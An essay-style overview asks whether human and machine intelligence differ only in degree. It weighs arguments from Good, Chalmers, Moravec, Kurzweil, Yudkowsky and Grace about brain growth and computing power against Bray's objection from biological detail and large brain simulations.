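# Do human and machine intelligence differ only in degree? The objection from how brains and computers physically compute

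## The claim, the objection and the terms

The degree thesis holds that human and machine intelligence differ only in amount. A person, a chimpanzee and a computer program would all have some amount of the same thing, and whatever increased it in one should increase it in the others. Some arguments for a technological singularity, a supposed point at which machine intelligence (or enhanced human intelligence) outruns ours and changes history abruptly, rely on this claim. In these arguments, more brain gave more intelligence in evolution, so more computing should give more intelligence in machines. *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, in Scientific American, explicitly says that what holds for biological intelligence should hold for artificial intelligence too, and that no discernible principle would keep an AI from outdoing every living person.

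People who raise the substrate objection reject that step. A substrate is the physical material and mechanism that carries out a computation, such as neural tissue or the silicon circuits on a chip. The objectors argue that because brains and computers compute by very different physical means, what happened as brains grew is no evidence of what will happen as computers grow.

### Degree and kind

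Two things differ in degree when one has more of a property they share, and in kind when one has a property the other lacks. Charles Darwin made the best-known use of this contrast in *The Descent of Man* (1871). He thought the gap between human and animal minds was immense, and imagined an ape admitting that it could plan a raid on a garden or break nuts with a stone, but could not shape the stone into a tool or do mathematics. Even so, he concluded that the difference "is certainly one of degree and not of kind", because memory, attention, curiosity, imitation and reason all appear in other animals, usually in a rudimentary form and sometimes in a well-developed one. He suggested that powers that seemed exclusively human, such as abstraction and self-consciousness, might be by-products of other advanced faculties, which in turn owed most to the long use of language.

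Darwin's theory required that human and animal minds differ in degree and not kind. He argued that if human powers were wholly different in nature from those of animals, nobody could have come to believe that they had developed gradually. His conclusion therefore rests on common descent. Apes and humans inherited the same type of nervous system, which developed to different degrees in each. Computers share no ancestor with either, so extending "degree and not kind" to machines requires a new argument. What that argument must prove depends on which of three things the phrase means.

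The claim that human and machine intelligence differ only in degree can be about tasks, mechanism or a common scale. As a claim about tasks, it means that both systems do the same things and one does them better, which one can check by giving both the same problems and comparing their scores. As a claim about mechanism, it means that both consist of the same sort of parts working in the same way, and one has more of them. Checking this requires examining how each system works internally, because scores are not direct evidence of mechanism. As a claim about a common scale, it means that a single measure of intelligence exists on which both systems have a place.

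In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) openly relies on the claim about scale. His version of the argument assumes that intelligence is a real property and that we can say which of two systems has more of it, and he grants that someone might reject both assumptions. He defines a superintelligent system as one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. This definition depends on both assumptions, because it makes sense only if mouse, human and machine lie along one line and the distances between them can be compared.

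A pair of systems can pass one of these tests and fail another. *Post-human mathematics* (2013) gives the example of holding a string of digits in short-term memory. A person can hold about seven digits and a computer vastly more, so on this task they differ in degree, but their mechanisms have little in common. The person holds the digits through the activity of living cells, while the computer stores them as electrical states in a memory chip, and adding more brain tissue would not turn one mechanism into the other. The scale test gives no clear result, because a single ranking needs a rule for weighing different tasks against each other. The computer is far ahead on digit memory, but the human would have been ahead on translation between languages, which early computers did badly.

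Darwin's ape is the opposite case. Its brain is made of the same kinds of cell as a human brain, so it is similar to humans in mechanism, but it can't do any mathematics.

These cases matter because people slide from one sense to another. *Post-human mathematics* does this. It reports that the mathematician John von Neumann compared brains and computers in detail and found that they function very differently, and it infers that computer intelligence would be quite different from ours. That may well be true, but the difference in mechanism does not establish it by itself, since in the digit example two different mechanisms do the same job.

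### Brains, computers and simulation

A neuron is a cell that carries signals. It receives them from other neurons at junctions called synapses. At most synapses, one cell releases a chemical that makes the next more or less likely to respond. If enough input arrives within a short time, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels along its output fibre to other synapses. Much of learning consists of changes in how strongly particular synapses pass signals on.

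A digital computer stores everything as patterns of two-valued digits and alters those patterns step by step, following instructions in time with a clock. An artificial neural network is a mathematical structure that usually runs on such a machine. Its units take their name from neurons, but each is a small piece of arithmetic. It multiplies its inputs *x* by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results together with a constant, and passes the total through a simple function:

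*y* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

Training changes the weights in small steps to bring the network's outputs closer to the desired ones. A network of this type has no spikes unless someone programs them in, and the chip it runs on has no part that corresponds to a synapse. So the mathematics can be "brain-like" even when the hardware is not.

Engineers measure a computer's capacity in FLOP/s, the number of FLOPs (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers) it can perform per second. Neurons do not work in decimal arithmetic, so a FLOP/s figure for a brain is an estimate of how much arithmetic a computer would need to stand in for it. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) reports estimates between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for a human brain. These can be reached by counting neurons and synapses, by scaling up from simulations of tiny parts of the brain, or by comparing the computing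 that speech recognition needs with the part of the brain that handles hearing. Any such estimate depends on a judgement about which details of the brain can be left out.

One digital computer can stand in for another by simulating it, however different their circuits, provided that it has enough memory and time. The host machine stores the other machine's complete state, applies that machine's rules to find the next state, replaces the old state with the new one, and repeats. Its outputs match the other machine's exactly, though they may arrive much more slowly. Two systems are functionally equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, whatever they are made of.

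A brain is harder to simulate because nobody has a full list of its states or rules, and many of its quantities vary smoothly instead of jumping between two values. A computer can still approximate such a system by advancing the equations in small time steps, as it does with the weather. Chalmers uses "emulation" for a simulation of internal processes detailed enough to replicate approximate patterns of behaviour. Whole brain emulation is the extreme case, a computer model of a particular brain detailed enough to reproduce what that brain does. How much detail is enough is one of the main points on which the two sides disagree.

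### The intelligence explosion

The argument that made this question urgent is older than the current use of the word "singularity". The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, each generation faster than the last, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion" and expected the first ultraintelligent machine by the year 2000.

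Chalmers separates this from a speed explosion, an idea that he traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that designers need two years of their own working time to double the speed of computers, and that the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years by the calendar, the next takes one, the one after that six months. The total is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

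after which speed would be infinite if physics imposed no limit, as it surely does. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as independent, and a system that merely runs faster does not count for him as more intelligent. That stipulation matters to the degree thesis, because speed is the one respect in which "more of the same" has a perfectly clear meaning for a computer.

Good's loop needs a machine that is better than people at designing machines. This is a claim about what the machine can do, and it doesn't assume that the machine resembles a brain inside. Brains are relevant to the earlier question of why, or how soon, we should expect such a machine. The growth of brains is one possible reason to expect it, and the substrate objection applies to that reason. Good did not think that engineers could ignore biology. He wrote that designing an ultraintelligent machine requires understanding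 more about the human brain or human thought or both. That wording allows for a designer who understands thinking without copying any brain tissue.

*Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Moor and colleagues, 2012), a collection of essays, brought biologists, philosophers and AI researchers into one debate on these matters. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) reports that, before then, academics in neuroscience and neighbouring fields had mostly dismissed believers in the singularity as people with no idea how hard it is to model a brain. The collection printed short replies after seventeen of its twenty chapters. In one, Randal Koene, an advocate of whole brain emulation, answers the biologist Dennis Bray, who doubts that anyone can yet build a brain on a computer.

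The editors, Eden and colleagues, sent their contributors fifteen questions. One asked what evidence supports the claim that machine intelligence has been rising, and whether that evidence can "be extrapolated reliably". Another asked the same about the intelligence of "carbon-based life", and a third asked at what level one would have to emulate a brain. The editors thus treated the trends in machines and living things separately, and each might be reliable within its own domain. The argument from brain growth also needs a justification for applying a result about living things to machines, and according to the substrate objection it lacks one.

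### Two forms of the objection

The objection comes in a weak form and a strong one, and critics do not always make clear which they are defending.

The weak form of the objection is that trends in brains are no evidence about machines, because brains and computers compute differently. Someone can accept this and still expect superintelligent machines within a few years, based on what machines themselves have done.

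The strong form of the objection says that, because brains and computers differ physically, computers cannot reach human intelligence, or cannot reach it at a feasible cost. The clause about cost covers critics who accept that a computer could simulate a brain in principle but think it would be absurdly expensive. An affordable machine that matched people at every intellectual task would refute the strong form. It would not count against the weak form, because the machine might have reached that level in a way nobody could have predicted from the history of brains.

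In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue from mathematics that a machine with human-level general intelligence is impossible. They claim no special power for living tissue. Building such a machine, they argue, requires emulating the human brain and nervous system in software, which in turn requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour. They hold that no such model is possible for a complex system, and that the brain is one. They conclude that machines cannot match even the general cognitive performance of a crow. The premise most open to attack is the first, that the machine must emulate a brain. If a machine can reach the same results without doing so, the difficulty of modelling brains does not rule it out, so Landgrebe and Smith spend part of the book arguing against the alternatives.

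Even a sound argument of this type might prove less than it seems to. The physicist Roger Penrose held that the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary computation captures, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held that human thought does not consist in following symbolic rules. Chalmers replies that neither view rules out an artificial system that uses the same processes. The idea of a singularity does not require the machine to be a classical computer. Defenders of the strong form therefore have to explain why engineers could not build the missing mechanism too, and a fact about silicon will not explain that.

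Consciousness is a separate question, and both forms of the objection can be made without it. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block have argued that even a perfect emulation of a brain might have no mind. Even if they are right, the emulation would still produce the brain's outputs, and an argument about surpassing human intellectual work depends on those outputs. Chalmers therefore measures intelligence by behaviour alone in his argument. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* defines superintelligence in a way that leaves open whether the system has experiences and whether it is a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. In their chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon give the example of chess programs, which pursue a goal and beat strong players whether or not they are conscious.

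## The case that the difference is one of degree

The argument from brain growth to superhuman machines is strongest when it has four premises:

1. In evolution, more brain brought more intelligence.
2. Brains grew mostly by adding more of the same components.
3. The computing capacity that people can build and afford keeps growing.
4. Machine intelligence depends on computing capacity in the same way that animal intelligence depended on brain.

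So machines will reach human intelligence and pass it.

The premise about components rules out the possibility that human brains owe their power to a new kind of part that ape brains lack. If they did, growth would not explain why humans are cleverer, and adding capacity to a machine might not make it cleverer. Premise 4 extends the result from animals to computers, which is the step the substrate objection disputes.

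Different authors hold different parts of the argument. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, comes closest to holding all of it. He estimated how much computer power would match brain tissue and predicted when cheap machines would have that much. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued mainly that technology grows exponentially. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, agreed that larger brains benefited our ancestors but attributed most of the difference between apes and humans to better algorithms. Chalmers reaches the conclusion without using brain size.

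### Moravec's conversion of brains into computers

For his conversion, Moravec needed a piece of nervous tissue whose work a computer program also does. He chose the retina, the thin layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. Its circuits pick out edges and movement, and about a million output fibres carry the results to the brain. Each fibre reports on one patch of the image, roughly ten times a second. Robot vision programs did a similar job and needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. Moravec measured computers in MIPS, millions of instructions per second, so matching the retina takes

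1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 1,000 MIPS.

He then scaled up by volume. A human brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres is about 100,000 times as large as a retina, which gives

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS,

or 10¹⁴ instructions a second. The factor of 100,000 is a rough one. Moravec describes the retina as less than a square centimetre in area and half a millimetre thick, and from those dimensions it follows only that the brain is at least 30,000 times as large.

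Moravec's estimate of 100 million MIPS is for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, not for a simulation of each neuron. Spread over 100 billion neurons, it comes to 1,000 instructions per neuron per second. Moravec admitted that this is probably too few to simulate a cell that can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses in that second. His calculation therefore assumes that programmers can leave out the cell-by-cell detail, as they had done for edge detection.

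Going from the retina to the whole brain requires a different assumption, that a cubic centimetre of brain does about as much computing as a cubic centimetre of retina. Anders Sandberg doubted this in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, where he commented on the article alongside Hanson (1998). He pointed out that the retina is flat, highly optimised and very regular, while the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is a dense three-dimensional network that may compute much more. He also preferred to count neurons. The brain has 10¹¹ to 10¹² of them and the retina 10⁸, so the ratio is 1,000 to 10,000 rather than 100,000. Sandberg concluded that Moravec's total might be ten to a hundred times too small, but this ratio lowers the total to between 1 and 10 million MIPS. His other estimate does raise it, to 10¹⁰ MIPS. For that estimate, he assumes 10¹⁴ links between small columns of cortical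 cells, about 100 spikes a second on each link and one instruction per spike.

Moravec, replying in the *Peer Commentary*, defended volume as the measure. Evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one twice as large, with the same energy and materials, so he expected it to get the most computing out of each unit of volume, however many cells that took. He granted that the retina might be denser in computing than average tissue, because vision matters so much, or less dense, because it has to stay transparent. Together, the methods give estimates from one million to ten billion MIPS, a 10,000-fold range. If computers double in power every year, as Moravec thought they were doing, that range shifts a forecast by only about 13 years.

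Moravec offered computer chess as an independent check on his estimate of the brain's computing power. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. A chess program on an ordinary computer uses about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's specialised chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS machine, about one-thirtieth of his figure for a brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply one-thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no separate evidence for that fraction, so the match gives his estimate little support. If Deep Blue had needed three times the power, or a tenth of it, then one-tenth or one three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

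The forecast also depended on price. The largest supercomputers of 1998 could already do a few million MIPS, but Moravec thought nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar machine to do what any person can do. He thought human-like machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. He extrapolated from the falling price of computing and expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

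### The ladder of animals

Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, applied the same conversion to other species. He put a gram of nervous tissue at about 50,000 MIPS, which gives every animal's brain an equivalent computing power. He called this a "risky extrapolation" to be used until something better was available. He also described what a robot with each amount of computing power should be able to do.

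| Animal | Computer power | What Moravec expected of a robot with that power |
|---|---|---|
| Guppy | 1,000 MIPS | Find its way reliably through unfamiliar buildings |
| Lizard | 5,000 MIPS | Do almost any simple chore that its program covers |
| Mouse | 100,000 MIPS | Learn from rewards and penalties as it works |
| Monkey | 5 million MIPS | Rehearse actions in a simulated world before trying them |
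| Human | about 100 million MIPS | Match a human brain |

The figures are loose. Three years later Moravec (2003), in *Robots, After All*, moved the lizard to 10,000 MIPS and the mouse to 300,000.

Moravec's comparison of robots with animals assumes that a gram of lizard brain does as much computing as a gram of monkey brain, so that the animals differ mainly in how much tissue they have. It also assumes that a robot with a mouse's computing power can have a mouse's abilities, which is true only if somebody writes the software. Moravec was confident of this second assumption because robots had already gained abilities as computing power rose. Vision programs could follow a white line at 1 MIPS, track complicated grey patches at 10 MIPS, and follow a road at 100 MIPS. He argued that AI had seemed to stand still from 1960 to 1990 because laboratories responded to falling prices by buying more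 computers instead of more powerful ones, so the typical research machine stayed near 1 MIPS. When the power of each machine rose in the 1990s, programs began to read text and recognise speech. This evidence comes from machines alone, so the weak form of the substrate objection does not affect it.

The economist Robin Hanson thought Moravec's examples of chess, image analysis and speech recognition were unrepresentative. Many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they expected processing speed to limit progress. They had chosen problems they thought were limited by how much knowledge a program contained, where faster machines need not bring faster progress. Hanson also objected that if computing power per researcher determined the rate of progress, one could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest.

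Moravec answered with a small model. In it, each of 1,000 researchers starts with 100 MIPS of computing power, human performance needs 100 million MIPS, and power doubles every year. The researchers have enough power in year 20, because 2²⁰ is about a million. Ten researchers with supercomputers costing $10 million a year each would have enough in year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could do the necessary trial and error by then. So even on his view, computing power determines the speed of progress only while enough people are searching for the programs to use it.

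John McCarthy, a founder of AI and Moravec's adviser, disagreed with him more deeply. According to Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, McCarthy held that existing computers were powerful enough and that the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* falls between the two, because it compares hardware trends with estimates of the brain's processing power, as Moravec did, but treats how to create the software as a separate question.

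Moravec also compared the history of computers with that of nervous systems. Worm-like animals with a few hundred neurons lived over 570 million years ago, and the first electromechanical computers, around 1940, stored a few hundred bits. Early fish with perhaps 100,000 neurons appeared about 470 million years ago, and computers had 100,000 bits of memory by 1955. Extending the comparison to humans, Moravec found that large computers grew about as much in a decade as large nervous systems did in 100 million years. He acknowledges that pairing one bit with one neuron is arbitrary, and rightly notes that another pairing would leave the growth rates unchanged. But we cannot infer from growth rates that a bit plays the same role in a computer's intelligence as a neuron does in an animal's.

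In 2003 Moravec turned the comparison into a forecast. Evolution took about 200 million years to get from the first nervous systems to brains like a guppy's, and robots had made similar progress in about 20 years. At that rate, the remaining 350 million years of evolution to humans should take robots about 35 years. The forecast assumes that evolutionary time is a fair measure of engineering difficulty, which Moravec states openly but does not defend.

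### Kurzweil's single curve

Moravec describes brains and computers as having parallel histories, while Kurzweil treats them as parts of one history. In *What's Your Law?*, Kurzweil (2004) describes his law of accelerating returns as a feedback process, in which each stage of evolution produces more capable methods that make the next stage faster. Evolution created humans, who created technology and now use it to create better technology. Kurzweil graphs major events, from the first cells to recent inventions. One axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the other shows how long it took for the next to follow. Both axes go up in powers of ten, and the points lie roughly along a straight line.

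In a text on the website Edge, Kurzweil notes that Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors on chips, was the fifth technology to give computing exponential growth. Earlier ones included electromechanical machines, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. This supports premise 3 because it suggests that computing can keep growing after one technology reaches its limits. Moravec recalls that in the mid-1970s experienced engineers gave detailed reasons why chips could not shrink much further, but progress then sped up. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* predicts that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate, and that machine intelligence will overtake human intelligence within a few decades.

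Critics reply that the brain is far too complex for anyone to reproduce on that timescale. Kurzweil answers that they mistakenly assume research will continue at its present pace, which he calls the "intuitive linear" view, when the tools for studying brains are improving exponentially. He also argues that the brain's initial design must be much simpler than the finished organ, because the design has to fit in the genome. By Moravec's figures, the human genome holds a few billion bits, while 100 trillion synapses storing one byte each would hold 800 trillion bits, at least about 100,000 times as much. Genes therefore cannot specify each connection, and Moravec concludes that the brain consists largely of regular structures that learning then shapes.

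The genome puts some limit on how long a description of the brain's starting design has to be, but a short description can still be very hard to find. The genome also produces a brain only with the help of living cells, so an engineer would have to understand their chemistry or replace it.

Kurzweil's curve is better evidence about the speed of change than about intelligence. It plots the gaps between events, and people tend to list recent events in finer detail than ancient ones, which would make the gaps shrink even if nothing had accelerated. Even if the acceleration is real, and brains and computers are both products of one long process, that is no reason to expect extra capacity to improve a computer as much as extra tissue improved a brain.

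### Chalmers on evolution and extendible methods

Chalmers also argues from evolution, but what he takes from it is that blind selection managed to produce intelligence at all. His argument has two premises:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, by mechanical means and without miracles.
2. If evolution did that, people can produce human-level AI, probably within centuries.

So there will be human-level AI, unless something like a disaster or a deliberate ban prevents it.

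Natural selection has no foresight. If it could produce intelligence, then people, who can plan, should in principle be able to do so much faster. A critic could reply that evolution needed enormous luck, or a history too complicated for anyone to repeat. Chalmers accepts that such replies are possible and claims only that the argument has some initial force. Neither this argument nor his separate argument from brain emulation needs premise 4. Engineers might succeed with quite different parts, and machines might gain from extra capacity quite differently from animals.

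Chalmers was sceptical of forecasts based on hardware. He thought the main obstacle was software, because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

He then argues that AI can go beyond human-level intelligence. He calls a method of producing intelligence extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but parents have no obvious way to improve the method and get geniuses. Emulating a brain more accurately only brings the copy closer to the original. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution look much more extendible, since people can nearly always improve a program, a learning algorithm or a selection procedure. If one of these methods leads to human-level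 AI, more work on it should lead beyond that level.

This is a weaker assumption than Moravec's, because the improvement might come from a better algorithm or longer training as well as from more hardware. It could still fail if each improvement helps less than the one before. Chalmers imagines a 10 per cent gain in intelligence that allows only a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Multiplying these gains gives

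1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21,

so the machines would never get more than about 21 per cent beyond the starting point. Whether real returns shrink like this is an empirical matter, and Yudkowsky looked for evidence in human ancestry.

### Yudkowsky on hominid brains

Yudkowsky asks how much a mind gains by using its abilities to improve itself, whether by adding hardware or finding better algorithms. On many problems in computer science, each equal step in performance takes several times as much computing as the step before. If intelligence works the same way, self-improvement soon stalls.

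He argues that hominids, meaning humans and their extinct relatives, are a counterexample to the claim that every kind of mind needs exponentially more hardware for each gain. Evolution did not take ten times as long over each successive improvement. *Australopithecus*, an ape-like ancestor, became *Homo sapiens* without anything like a hundredfold increase in brain size, and human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzees'. This argument does not depend on any likeness between brains and computers, because a single exception is enough to refute a claim about every kind of mind.

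Yudkowsky infers that most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees is in their algorithms, that is, in how their brains process information. Selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if a brain four times larger had been enough to make an ape human, the change would probably have taken much less time than it did. This is a serious problem for premise 2. Human brains may well consist of the same types of cell as ape brains, but if evolution had to rearrange those cells to get the benefit, their arrangement mattered more than their number.

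He still draws an inference from the growth in brain size, using an argument from economics. The human brain consumes about 20 per cent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same thinking on 19 per cent. If more thinking would bring little extra advantage, selection should favour a smaller brain and use the saved energy elsewhere, perhaps on the immune system. But hominid brains grew. Better algorithms must therefore have made additional brain tissue more valuable than before. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. When lamps become more efficient, for example, people may spend more on lighting in total, because each unit of electricity now gives more light.

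The argument establishes that bigger brains gave a growing advantage in producing surviving offspring. In a post introducing the paper, Yudkowsky warns against reading this as direct evidence of how intelligence scales with brain size.

Humans are far more numerous than chimpanzees, and they pass on knowledge through speech and writing. The more we credit a Moon landing to this shared knowledge, the less we can credit it to the individual brain. Our ancestors may have crossed a threshold when they began to accumulate knowledge. If so, larger brains or better machines cannot gain by crossing it again. One of Yudkowsky's answers is that humans may be only just past the threshold, and that machines able to copy whole skills from one to another could accumulate far more knowledge.

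He concludes only that large gains in machine intelligence need not require exponentially more hardware. He considers it almost certain that evolution, human engineers and AI systems face different curves of difficulty. He also thinks it pointless to predict AI by extending Moore's law, because what a given amount of hardware can do changes whenever the algorithms improve. If he is right, no fixed number of MIPS on Moravec's ladder corresponds to human intelligence.

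### The narrow human range

Katja Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, rejects another argument for rapid progress. According to this argument, the brains of the slowest and the sharpest humans are almost identical, so the whole human range must be a narrow band within the space of possible intelligence. An AI that reached the bottom of the band would then pass the top almost at once. Grace replies that the smartest people may have better-functioning examples of the same brain design rather than better designs.

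Grace compares people to rocket cars that look much the same, though some do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. A slow car with a broken fuel tank already contains almost all the design work of a fast one and needs only an afternoon of repairs. An amateur's homemade car may need two centuries of engineering after it first crawls, though its builder might expect it to be racing soon. Grace also points out that a dead person's brain can closely resemble a living one. AI outperformed dead humans long ago, and nobody took that as a sign that it was about to overtake the living.

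Grace's other reply explains why people might vary so much in intelligence. Selection removes harmful mutations, but new ones keep appearing. If these mutations cause much of the variation, its size depends on the balance between the two processes. The variation would be similar whether improving on the human design was easy or nearly impossible, so it isn't evidence of how hard the engineering is. She allows that it would be useful evidence for engineers if the harm from a single mutation were closely related to the difficulty of designing an equally large improvement.

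The reply shows only that the similarity of human brains is poor evidence that AI will cross the human range quickly. It does not show that AI will cross it slowly. The reply also fits badly with the idea that intelligence depends only on brain size. Yudkowsky observes that John von Neumann was far more than twice as productive a scientist as the average person, though his brain was apparently less than twice the average size.

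## The objection that brains and computers work in physically different ways

Moravec's conversion of brain tissue into MIPS leaves out nearly everything about how the tissue works. The biologist Dennis Bray doubts that a computer model that leaves out so much would still be a brain. In *Brain Versus Machine* (2012), his chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses*, he mainly criticises researchers who want to build a brain on a computer. One of them, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, said in 2009 that a human brain could be built within ten years. Bray's evidence also bears on premise 4 of the argument from brain growth, that machine intelligence depends on computing capacity the way animal intelligence depended on brain tissue.

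### Bray's two questions

Bray gives very different answers to two questions: how far machines can perform the same mental functions as people, and how closely their internal workings resemble those of a brain.

Bray is optimistic about what machines will be able to do. By 2012 computers could drive cars and recognise faces, and IBM's program Watson had beaten two champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, whose questions are full of puns and allusions. Machines still could not see as well as people do, and they did badly at conversation, cooking a meal from scratch and doing several things at once. But Bray thought it rash to call any function permanently out of reach, and concluded that within a decade machines could at least match people at any intellectual task that could be specified. *Brain vs. Machine*, a shorter summary of his argument, makes one exception for sentience, or awareness,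 which nobody knows how to install in a machine. Conversation no longer belongs on his list of weaknesses, because chatbots that run on artificial neural networks can now hold long conversations.

This is a large but limited concession. Bray had in mind a separate machine that engineers build for each task, rather than one machine with a human range of abilities. But Good's intelligence explosion needs a machine that excels at designing machines, and designing machines is an intellectual task someone could specify. If Bray's forecast covers that task, he has granted the first step of Good's loop.

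Bray doubts that brains and computers work in the same way. Engineers look for the best solution that current methods allow, which is rarely the one evolution found. He thinks even artificial neural networks resemble biology only superficially. They go back to the 1940s, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described nerve cells as simple logical switches and Donald Hebb suggested that synapses grow stronger when the cells on both sides are active together. As the networks became more useful, their connection with the brain weakened. Bray thinks it would be hard to find a circuit in the brain that works like a standard neural network. Researchers who study a real circuit rarely know all its inputs and outputs, or the rules by which its connections change.

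### What living tissue contains

A simple neural network represents a synapse as a single number, but a real synapse, Bray points out, contains many hundreds of kinds of protein that interact in complex ways. The cell constantly breaks down and replaces these proteins, making some of them at the synapse itself. The synapse grows or shrinks as the animal learns. Most models leave out the effects of hormones, blood flow and glia (brain cells other than neurons).

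Bray's evidence about wiring comes from how brains form their connections. In a developing brain, the tips of growing nerve fibres follow chemical signals towards the cells they will connect to. The brain then prunes many of these connections and keeps others, depending on how the animal uses them. This continues in adulthood, so each mammal's brain is wired differently from every other brain and from how it was wired earlier. As far as anyone knows, building a brain takes years of development inside an active body. Bray had never seen anyone suggest how to do that in silicon.

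He also suspects that neuroscientists focus on electrical activity partly because it is easy to measure. Living cells can sense their surroundings and respond chemically, without any electrical signal. In neurons, chemical events alter the size and frequency of spikes and the sensitivity of synapses. Dendritic spines, the tiny outgrowths where many synapses sit, can change within minutes.

Memory may depend on events inside cells too. An animal that repeatedly hears a tone and then feels a puff of air on its eye learns to blink when the puff is due. In *The Coding Question*, Gallistel (2017) infers from electrical recordings that a Purkinje cell, a large neuron in the cerebellum, stores the interval between tone and puff through some internal mechanism rather than in changeable synapses. If that is right, counting synapses misses part of the brain's memory. But the finding concerns one very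 simple kind of learning, and other memories may well depend on synapses.

Counting neurons has a similar problem. Bray describes an experiment that tracked individual dendritic spines in the part of a mouse's brain that handles sound. Spines on a single neuron could respond to different pitches, in no obvious order, and an active spine did not always make the neuron fire. Much of the computing seemed to happen within the cell's branches. This strengthens Sandberg's doubt about scaling up from the retina by volume, because the amount of computing inside cells may vary from one tissue to another. It does not refute Moravec's estimate, since he based it on what a piece of tissue achieves and not on the number of its parts.

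This is good evidence that brains and computers work by different mechanisms, but it doesn't show how many of these details a machine would need to do the same work. Koene, for example, replies that a model has to capture only each neuron's inputs and outputs.

### Two simulated brains

Bray discusses two projects that tried to reproduce the brain's structure in software. Izhikevich and Edelman (2008), in *Large-scale model of mammalian thalamocortical systems*, simulated a million neurons of 22 types in the cortex and the thalamus, which relays signals to and from the cortex. They took the shape of the cortex and its long-range connections from a scan of a human brain, the local circuits from the visual cortex of cats, and the firing patterns from rat cells. Bray says the model had a billion synapses, but Izhikevich and Edelman report almost half a billion, about 500 for each neuron. Their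 cluster of 60 processors took a minute to simulate one second of activity.

At first the activity died out within a second. Izhikevich and Edelman then made every synapse release its chemical at random about once a second, while the synapses adjusted their own strengths. After half an hour of simulated time they switched off the random releases, and the network stayed active by itself. It produced waves and rhythms like those in a living cortex, though nobody had programmed them in. It was also so sensitive that one extra spike in one neuron changed the activity of the entire network within half a second. But the simulation had no sensory input and controlled no body, so its activity accomplished no task.

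*The Cat is Out of the Bag* (Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues, 2009) describes a far larger simulation by a team from IBM and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The team used a supercomputer with 147,456 processors to simulate about a billion (10⁹) neurons and ten trillion (10¹³) synapses, more than a cat's cortex has. Modha (2009), the IBM researcher who presented the work, gives 1.62 billion neurons and 8.61 trillion synapses for the cat-sized model in *Archives for 2009*, a page from his blog. The computer had 144 terabytes of memory, which left fewer than 20 bytes for each synapse, too few to describe hundreds of interacting proteins. By Modha's figures, the simulation ran 83 to 1,000 times slower than a living brain, although Vu (2009), in *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner*, called it "near real-time".

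Bray judged the simulation less effective than an electric kettle. The simulation could not smell food, or tell day from night or up from down. Modha had not claimed that it could, and said that the simulated cat "does not chase the rat". He saw the program as a research tool, because neuroscience could not yet explain how to wire up a thinking system.

Bray is wrong about some details of these models. He writes that the connections in the IBM simulation never changed, but Modha describes synapses that strengthen and weaken by rules. He also writes that no simulation sent signals back as well as forward or altered its own properties with experience. But Izhikevich and Edelman's network sent signals round in loops, and its synapses changed with activity, as Bray notes earlier in the chapter. His complaint still holds in a narrower form, because neither network grew its wiring through development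 or adapted it to an outside world.

The failure of IBM's simpler simulation does not establish that missing biological detail was to blame, because a more detailed simulation did not produce behaviour either. Markram, who called the IBM claim a hoax, blamed the missing detail. Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as ‘Hoax’ by Rival Scientist* (2009) quotes his complaint that IBM's simulated neurons had no branches and no detailed ion channels, the pores that let electric charge through a cell's membrane. Markram's own model had both, but the neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski, in Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* (2010), judged that both simulations looked more like sleep or epilepsy than like the behaviour of a cat. Neither had senses or any way to move, and both lacked important parts of the brain, such as the cerebellum.

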